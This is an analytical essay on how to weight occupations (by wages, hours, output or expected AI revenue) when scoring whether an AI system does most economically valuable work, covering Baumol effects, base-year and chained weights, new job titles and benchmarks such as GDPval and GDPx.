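Suppose machines cut the price of what a developer does in an hour from $60 to $6, and the price of what a clerk does in an hour from $30 to $3. The price of an hour of care rises from $15 to $20 because of the cost disease. The machines' success rates are still 0.9 for the developer's work, 0.8 for the clerk's and 0.1 for care.

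| σ | Developers' weight | Clerks' weight | Aides' weight | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% | 87% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 12% | 75% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 24% | 52% | 46% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 60% |
| 2 | 48% | 48% | 4% | 82% |

In the first row, where σ = 0, buyers still want 10 hours' worth of software, 20 of clerical work and 40 of care, which now cost $60, $60 and $800. The machine can do $182 of the $920 total, or 20%.

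At the same prices, the same machine scores anywhere from 20% to 82% depending on σ, and it passes only if σ is above about 0.78. Most of the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are lower, so the machine would probably fail. A σ of 2 is hard to believe for these three occupations, because if total spending stayed at $1,800 an hour, clients would have to cut care from 40 hours to about 3 and buy more than 14 times as much software.

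A 90% price cut may also be too much to assume while people still check the machine's work. On GDPval's figures, the cost of checking limits the saving to about 75%, even if the model's work is always good enough. If software and clerical work became 75% cheaper instead of 90%, the score at σ = 0 would be about 30%, so the machine would still fail.

The value of σ can change too. Coey (2025) points out that when one sector becomes much more productive than another, people have a strong incentive to find ways of replacing what the slow sector produces. Code can't literally stand in for a house, as he says, but more things may turn out to be replaceable than one would expect. If a sensor and an app later spared clients some of an aide's visits, buyers would shift spending away from care, and σ would be higher than past data suggested. (The autoflation measure in the Remote Labor Index avoids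 the question by keeping the list of projects fixed, which amounts to assuming that σ is zero.)

### A third of spending for nearly all the tasks

When σ is below 1, a measure based on current spending can stay low even as machines take over almost everything. Aghion and colleagues model an economy in which machines do a share β of tasks and people do the rest. In their model,

spending on automated tasks / spending on other tasks = (β / (1 − β))^(1/σ) × (K / L)^((σ−1)/σ)

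where K is the quantity of machines and L the quantity of labour, in units that produce equal amounts of a task. Automating more tasks raises the ratio. Adding more machines lowers it when σ is below 1, because plentiful machines make automated work cheap.

If σ = 0.5 and machines do 90% of tasks, the ratio of spending on automated tasks to spending on the rest is 81 divided by K/L. Automated tasks then get 90% of spending when there are 9 machines for every worker, but a third when there are 162. A system that could do exactly the automated tasks would pass in the first economy and fail in the second, although it could do 90% of tasks in both.

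In one of the paper's simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Automated work rises from nothing to about a third of GDP and then levels off, even though the share of tasks that machines do keeps rising towards 100%. If tasks are weighted by current spending, a system that could do all of the automated work and nothing else would never do "most" work in this economy.

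That result depends on the assumed pace of automation. Aghion and colleagues say that economists don't know enough to tell whether the spread of automation or the fall in its price will dominate. Adding machines also has the opposite effect on spending shares if σ is above 1. But the simulation shows that machines could score low because they had become extremely cheap, not because they were bad at most work.

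### Automation can raise or lower an occupation's pay

So far each occupation's work has had one price, but machines usually take over some of an occupation's tasks and leave the rest to people. The price of an hour of the remaining work can then rise or fall. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the direction depends on how much skill the lost tasks required. If machines take the easy tasks, the remaining job demands more expertise, so fewer people can do it and pay rises. Pay falls if machines take the hard tasks, because more people can then do the job.

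In the data, automation raised pay and reduced employment in occupations where it removed inexpert tasks, and lowered pay and increased employment where it removed expert ones. This would explain why occupations that did a lot of routine work have often seen pay rise and employment fall as that work was automated. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) apply the theory to an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. Productivity rises whichever tasks are automated, but the effects on pay and employment depend on whether those tasks needed expertise.

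Here is what might happen to the clerks in the three-occupation example, with invented figures:

| Tasks that machines take over | Clerks' hourly pay | Number of clerks | Wage bill per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | 20 | $600 |
| Routine filing | $36 | 15 | $540 |
| Difficult correspondence | $24 | 28 | $672 |

When filing is automated, clerks' pay rises by a fifth, but their weight in a wage-weighted score falls because there are fewer of them. When correspondence is automated, their pay falls and their weight rises. Either way, the change in weight moves the machine's overall score by only about one percentage point if its success at clerical work stays at 0.8. Which tasks remain matters more. If the machine can't do them, its success will be far below 0.8 the next time anyone tests it on a clerk's job.

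A task's price can also move in different directions in different occupations. Autor and Thompson note that a task may be expert work in one occupation and inexpert in another. If drafting formal letters were the hardest part of a clerk's job but the easiest part of a lawyer's, a machine that drafts them could lower clerks' pay and raise lawyers'. A tester would then have no single wage to use as the new value of letter drafting.

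### Wages when AI can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers the extreme case of an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which holds back growth if nobody does it, from supplementary work, which does not. As computing power expands, machines take over all bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what the worker does, and labour's share of GDP approaches zero. Fortune (2026) describes that cost as a ceiling on the value of human work, and a low one in the long run.

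Wages would then roughly track how hard each job is for machines, which they may not do today. Suppose the computing power needed to replace a worker for an hour cost $2 for a developer, $1 for a clerk and $10 for an aide. If hourly wages settled at those levels, aides would earn the most because their work cost the most to automate. A wage-weighted score would then give the most weight per hour to the work that was hardest for machines. But wages would reach those levels only after machines could do everything, and by then the machines would score 100% with any weights.

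Wages may not end up there. In Aghion and colleagues' simulation, people keep about two thirds of all income because machines never quite take over the last essential tasks, whereas in Restrepo's model they do. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the outcome depends on how complex human tasks can get. Wages collapse if there is a limit and machines reach it, but they may rise forever if there are always enough more complex tasks for people to do.

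These models differ on whether wages end up high or low, but in all of them automation changes what work pays. None gives a reason to expect pay to be a stable measure of machines during the transition.

### Base-year, current and chained weights

Statisticians who measure economic growth have a similar problem, since prices and the mix of goods change from year to year. They can keep the weights of one base year, switch to current weights, or chain the weights. Chaining means measuring each year's change with that year's weights and then adding up the changes. For a machine's score,

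Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + Σ wᵢₜ × (sᵢₜ − sᵢₜ₋₁)

where t is the year. If the machine doesn't improve, every term in the sum is zero and its score stays the same, whatever happens to prices.

Suppose the prices in the three-occupation example change as before, with σ = 0. The following year, the care robot from the earlier example raises the machine's success at care from 0.1 to 0.6.

| Weights | At the start | After prices change | After care improves |
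|---|---|---|---|
| Base-year | 60% | 60% | 77% |
| Current | 60% | 20% | 63% |
| Chained | 60% | 60% | 103% |

The final chained score is above 100%, although the machine still fails at two fifths of the care work. The machine got full credit for software and clerical work while they were expensive, then a large credit for care once care dominated spending. If it had improved at care before prices changed, its chained score would have been 77%, with the same final abilities and prices. Real GDP has no upper limit, so statisticians can chain it without exceeding one. Chaining would be a reasonable way to report how much a machine improved in a given year, but a poor way to decide whether it had passed a threshold.

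Current weights suit forecasting but are awkward for a definition. Suppose two companies release identical machines two years apart, and the first machine causes the price changes in the table. The first machine counted as AGI because it scored 60% at release, but the second scores 20% and doesn't count. If OpenAI used current weights to decide when to assist a rival, it could have to assist the first company but not the second.

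Base-year weights avoid this. Davidson (2023) used them in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Cognitive" covers anything that a person could in principle do remotely or that the brain does, so it includes the part of a plumber's job spent making sense of what is under the sink. His simulations gave a median of about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years.

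Davidson estimated that AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP, because people earn roughly half of the $100 trillion total. He acknowledged that Baumol effects would then shrink the automated tasks' share of GDP. Because the weights are fixed in 2020, this shrinkage can't push AI back below 20% once it reaches that level. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the technical account of his model, explains that it draws on the work of Aghion and colleagues, so automated and human tasks can gain or lose importance in his simulated economy while the milestones stay fixed.

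The choice of year affects Davidson's starting point but not his end point. A system that can do 20% of the work by 2020 values might be able to do 15% or 25% by another year's values, but a system that can do every task on the list scores 100% with any weights. The "most" in a definition like OpenAI's falls between 20% and 100%, so that definition needs a base year more than Davidson's end point does. No year is obviously right. Davidson's blog post uses values from 2022 instead of 2020, which probably makes little difference because the years are so close.

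Even with fixed weights, the definition still depends on prices. AI can "readily" do a task only if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. Profit depends on current wages rather than those of 2020. If clerks' wages fell far enough, adopting AI would no longer be profitable, and clerical work would stop counting as work AI could readily do.

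### Work that did not exist in the base year

The main problem with base-year weights is that they become outdated. Davidson lists this as a weakness of his own measure, since new tasks keep appearing and AI will add to them. Autor and colleagues estimated how much work an old list would miss by comparing successive editions of an index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the job titles people write on their forms. When Census staff repeatedly see a title that they can't match to an existing one, managers decide whether to add it. "Airplane designer" entered the 1950 edition, "mental-health counselor" the 1970 edition and "cybersecurity analyst" the 2018 edition.

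"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work. A machine that could do all the work under the 1940 titles and none of the rest would score 100% measured against employment in 1940, but about 40% measured against employment in 2018.

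The 60% is approximate, because the Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each detailed title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if half of an occupation's titles were new, half of its workers held new titles. When they checked this against complete records from 1940, occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of workers in those titles, but the share of workers rose less than one for one with the share of titles.

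The estimate also exaggerates how different the new work is. Autor and colleagues say that new titles often reflect new expertise within an existing activity, or a niche that has grown, rather than "a fundamentally new human endeavor". "Solar photovoltaic electrician" is a new title, but a machine that could do everything an electrician did in 1940 could already do much of the job. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, but sommeliers had been recommending wine long before that. The Census Bureau also doesn't systematically delete obsolete titles, so the index can't show how much of the work listed in 1940 has disappeared.

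If new job titles had appeared at a steady rate, they would have accounted for an additional 1.2% or so of employment each year. A list from 2020 would then miss roughly 7% of employment by 2026 and 11% by 2030. That could change the result for a machine that scored 52%, but not for one that scored 80%. The problem is much worse for long forecasts, such as the 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, because by then a quarter of workers might have job titles that nobody held when the experts answered.

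Workers in new jobs also tend to earn a premium because their expertise is scarce, according to *What makes new work different from more work?*, the MIT Stone Center's summary of a 2026 paper by the same four economists. An old list therefore leaves out a larger share of wages than of employment. Autor and colleagues found that, since 1980, new work has appeared mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Language models are most likely to be useful in the professions, so it isn't clear whether leaving out new work makes a machine's score too high or too low.

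Testers can reduce the problem by moving the base year forward every five or ten years and publishing the score under both the old and new weights each time. In the example with the better care robot, they would report 77% under the old weights and 63% under the new. Readers could then see that the 14-point difference came from prices, not the machine.

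## Weights that could replace wages

Fixing a base year keeps later price changes out of a machine's score, but the score still depends on what jobs paid in that year. Testers could weight work by something other than pay. The table applies five kinds of weight to the machine in the three-occupation example. The output row assumes that customers pay $1,500 for what the developers produce in an hour, $700 for what the clerks produce and $800 for what the aides produce. The last row assumes that AI companies' revenue from each occupation is proportional to the wages of the work the machine can do.

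| Weights | Developers | Clerks | Aides | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per occupation | 33% | 33% | 33% | 60% |
| Wages | 33% | 33% | 33% | 60% |
| Workers, or hours if all work the same hours | 14% | 29% | 57% | 41.4% |
| Value of output | 50% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Expected AI revenue | 50% | 44% | 6% | 81% |

Equal weights and wages give the same score here only because the three occupations have equal wage bills.

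### Occupations, workers and hours

Giving every occupation the same weight measures how many kinds of work a machine can do, which is close to what "general" means in ordinary speech. But the score depends on how statisticians divide work into occupations. If they split developers into web, database and game developers, the machine's score would rise from 60% to 72%, even though nobody's work had changed.

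Weighting by number of workers avoids this, because splitting an occupation also splits its workers. But researchers often add a cut-off and report the share of workers who have at least half of their tasks covered. The cut-off can matter far more than the weights. *Working with AI* (2025), which matched chatbot use to occupations, found that almost nobody had half of their tasks covered, weighted by importance, when a task needed 1% of chat activity to count as covered, but almost everybody did when it needed only 0.01%.

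Counting workers also gives a part-time job the same weight as a full-time one. If the aides work 20 hours a week and everyone else works 40, the machine still scores 41% by workers, but 54% by hours, which is enough to pass. The official US wage statistics don't include the hours needed to correct for this, so testers would need another source.

Weighting work by hours removes the effect of differences in pay. An hour of kitchen work counts the same in Delhi as in Chicago, and licences or generous employers affect the weights only if they change how much people work. In the example with a flatter pay scale, the machine's wage-weighted score fell from 60% to 44.7%, but its hour-weighted score is 41.4% under both pay scales. Testers can also include unpaid work without pricing it. Adding the 40 unpaid carers from the earlier example, assuming they work the same hours as everyone else, gives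 a score of 30%.

Hours still reflect how the economy uses people, though. When the number of aides rises from 40 to 160, the machine's score by hours falls from 41% to 22%, just as its score by wages fell. If employers give the machine all the work it can do and the displaced workers find no other jobs, its score by hours on the old tasks falls to 19%. Weighting by hours also gives extra weight to inefficient work. If new rules made clerks fill in every form twice, so that 40 clerks were needed to do what 20 did before, the machine would score 50%.

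Testers who wanted to weight by hours at every level would also need to know how much time workers spend on each task, which O\*NET doesn't record. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) splits each O\*NET task into three to six subtasks and gives each subtask a share of the task's time. But it weights tasks by relevance, not hours, when it combines them into an occupation's score.

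### Output and AI revenue

The value of a sector's output includes the contribution of buildings and equipment as well as workers. Real estate is the largest of GDPval's sectors, and much of its output is rent, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. Weighting by output would count this rent as part of the value of the work that estate agents and property managers do.

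Output is also hard to divide among occupations. Statisticians can measure what a home-care company produces, but not how much of it comes from scheduling and how much from care. GDP shares are therefore more useful for choosing industries to sample than for weighting the jobs within them.

Expected AI revenue measures where AI companies are likely to make money. Used as a weight, it is partly circular, because a machine earns little from work it does badly. On the assumption in the table, the score is

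S = Σ Wᵢsᵢ² / Σ Wᵢsᵢ

where Wᵢ is an occupation's wage bill and sᵢ is the machine's success there. This is never lower than the wage-weighted score, and it is higher whenever the machine does better in some occupations than in others. The machine's failure at care costs it almost nothing, because care brings in only 6% of the revenue.

A forecast of revenue from better future machines would be less circular. But it would depend on competition and prices as well as the machines' ability, as OpenAI and Microsoft's reported profit target did.

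### GDPx

The strongest case against using occupational statistics at all also rests on revenue. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a test by SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mostly from sectors where the most capable models pay for themselves, so they call it "a mistake" to build a general benchmark on shares of GDP or on O\*NET.

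The argument makes good sense for anyone tracking the most capable models. These models are expensive, and many jobs don't need them. menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $51.41 per task on GDPx. A buyer might pay that for help designing a chip, but a quarter of GDPval's tasks are worth $71 or less, which leaves little to save after someone has checked the work. GDPx's tasks are probably longer than GDPval's, so the same model would cost less per task on GDPval. If buyers keep using cheap models for ordinary work, a test that samples the whole economy will mostly measure abilities that no longer distinguish the best models.

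GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields:

- chip design, hardware design and software engineering
- cybersecurity, biology and materials science
- finance, law and quantitative trading
- recursive self-improvement, meaning AI research that improves AI, and alignment, meaning work on making AI systems behave as intended

GDPx deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. It uses expected revenue to choose its fields but not to weight them, much as GDPval uses wages to choose occupations. Each field has the same weight, so alignment counts as much as software engineering regardless of the revenue from either.

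Models work in simulated workplaces for up to eight hours per task by default, and their scores are averages over three attempts. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance example in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. GDPval's prompts, by contrast, contain everything the model needs.

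When GDPx launched on 2 November, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. A different sample of 206 tasks could move a score of 12% by about two points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The order also depends on which fields are counted. Safety filters sometimes stopped models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report, says that GPT-6 Astra moves from third to first without those three fields. It adds that every model scored zero in law and that only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Without law and finance, Opus 5.5's average would be 14.7%.

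Scores had risen by late November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. They also published a ranking that leaves out the three filtered fields and gives partial credit, and they accept that one could argue for either ranking. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a buyer who needs the work done, but less sense for someone measuring what a model can do.

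### Who made GDPx, and what it leaves out

SemiAnalysis sells industry forecasts, stock-market research and consulting to customers that include large cloud companies, hedge funds and private equity firms. 鉅亨網's *AI時代最強情報商 SemiAnalysis如何左右全球半導體市場？*, a Chinese financial news article, says the firm expects revenue of more than $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million in 2025. It also reports criticism of the firm for helping to launch investment funds in two industries within a month of publishing negative reports on those industries, though defenders say such funds take months to prepare. GDPx's choice of fields assumes that expensive AI will find buyers, and many of SemiAnalysis's customers have money at stake in whether it does.

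Fourteen companies supplied the tasks, and according to Tamindir they sell training data to AI developers. The trade is crowded, and in *RL Environments and RL for Science* SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling simulated settings in which models practise tasks. A supplier benefits when models fail at the kind of task it sells, because developers then have a reason to buy more. A conference talk reported by AI Engineer (2026) criticised this arrangement, in which one company controls both the test and the material for passing it. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* website lists only one supplier for each of nine fields, so one company's idea of legal work can determine an eleventh of the score.

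This is a reason to compare the results with other tests, though it doesn't show that the tasks are bad. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate on Harvey LAB-AA, a separate test of legal assignments, so at least one of those models passes some legal tasks. The zeros at GDPx's launch therefore reflect its particular tasks and all-or-nothing grading more than how models perform in law as a whole.

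A more basic objection is that a test of the most profitable fields doesn't measure generality, although Kan and colleagues say they want GDPx to be the best test of "general agentic capabilities". Suppose nearly all AI revenue in the three-occupation example came from software, so testers examined only the developers' work. The machine would score 90%, but so would a machine that could only write software, even though its wage-weighted score would be 30%.

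Kan and colleagues could reply that a model able to design chips and run a private equity deal will manage easier work too, but while that often holds for people, it holds less reliably for machines. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what its user wants. Kan and colleagues agree that the model is unpleasant to work with, but they think most of its critics don't have problems hard enough to show its strengths. They may be right, but understanding ordinary requests is part of almost every job, so a test of general ability should include it.

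### Reporting a range

Testers could publish results by occupation, calculate the score under several defensible sets of weights, and claim that a machine does "most" of the work only if it passes under all of them. Scale AI already does something similar for the Remote Labor Index, reporting both an automation rate and dollars earned.

The table compares the original machine with one that has more even success rates (0.6 for developers' work, 0.7 for clerks' and 0.4 for aides').

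| Weights | Original machine | More even machine |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per occupation | 60% | 57% |
| Wages | 60% | 57% |
| Hours | 41% | 51% |
| Value of output | 66% | 57% |
| Expected AI revenue | 81% | 59% |

The original machine scores higher under four of the five weightings, but only the more even machine passes under all five. Failing the original machine over a single weakness is reasonable because generality requires breadth, and a machine that passes only when care work counts for little has a weak claim to being general. The rule isn't impossibly strict, since the original machine would pass under every weighting if it could do just over a quarter of the care work instead of a tenth.

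The rule can also give a clear negative answer. On Dingel and Neiman's figures, a machine that could do only the jobs people can do from home would fail both by wages and by number of jobs. If it could also do a tenth of the work in other jobs, it would pass by wages but still fail by number of jobs, and the report should then state that the answer depends on the weights.

Someone still has to decide which weightings are defensible. If testers allowed any weights, the original machine's score would range from 10%, with all the weight on care, to 90%, with all the weight on software. To pass under every weighting, a machine would then have to do more than half of the work in every occupation, which is closer to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition than to the Charter's. Testers should therefore publish their list of weightings before they see any results. Leaving expected AI revenue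 off the list would not make "most" easier or harder to claim, at least on the assumption used here, because the score weighted by that revenue is never lower than the score weighted by wages.

Each occupation's result is still a weighted average of results on its tasks. The usual choices of weights seem to matter little at this level, as Gan found. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored how suitable tasks are for AI training, and found a correlation of 0.9995 between occupation scores that weighted tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings and scores that weighted them equally. Weights based on hours or pay can still differ much more, as they did for the inspectors.

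### When one system is at least as good everywhere

Comparing two systems is sometimes possible without any weights. If system A does at least as well as system B in every occupation, A dominates B, and

S(A) − S(B) = Σ wᵢ × (aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0

because no weight is negative and neither is any of the differences. The original machine, for example, dominates one with success rates of 0.85, 0.7 and 0.05. Nobody needs to settle what an aide's hour is worth to know which of the two is better at this work. Dominance doesn't show that either machine does "most" of it, though.

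The original machine and the more even one can't be ranked this way, because each is better at something. Testers can still report the weight at which the ranking changes. If developers and clerks share the remaining weight equally, the original machine is ahead when care has less than 40% of the total weight. Care has 33% by wages and 57% by hours, so weighting by wages favors the original machine and weighting by hours favors the more even one.

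When one real system does better overall than another, it often still does worse at some kinds of work. Snorkel AI's *Grok 4.5 testing results* reports that Grok 4.5 passed 29% of about 2,000 professional tasks, compared with 22% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for Claude Opus 4.8. Grok led clearly in law, education and healthcare, but GPT-5.5 did better in construction and Opus 4.8 did better on financial managers' work. Snorkel sells the tasks as training data, and Grok ran with different software from the other two. Grok would still lead under most weightings, but not under one that gave enough weight to construction or financial management.

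In a closer contest, a small revision to the test can change the result. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how Artificial Analysis revised its general index of AI models twice in a week in September. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the original version and by 57 to 55 on the second, and the two tied at 53 on the third. Fable was better at knowledge work and scientific computing, and Astra was better at command-line software work and automating workflows, so the ranking depended on how much of each kind of work the index included.

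Dominance is also hard to observe because test results are noisy. Suppose A is better than B in all of GDPval's 44 occupations, and has a 90% chance of scoring at least as well as B on the few tasks sampled from each. The chance that A scores at least as well in all 44 is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. Testers would do better to check whether A is worse in any occupation by more than chance can explain, and to test more tasks in the occupations where the answer is unclear.
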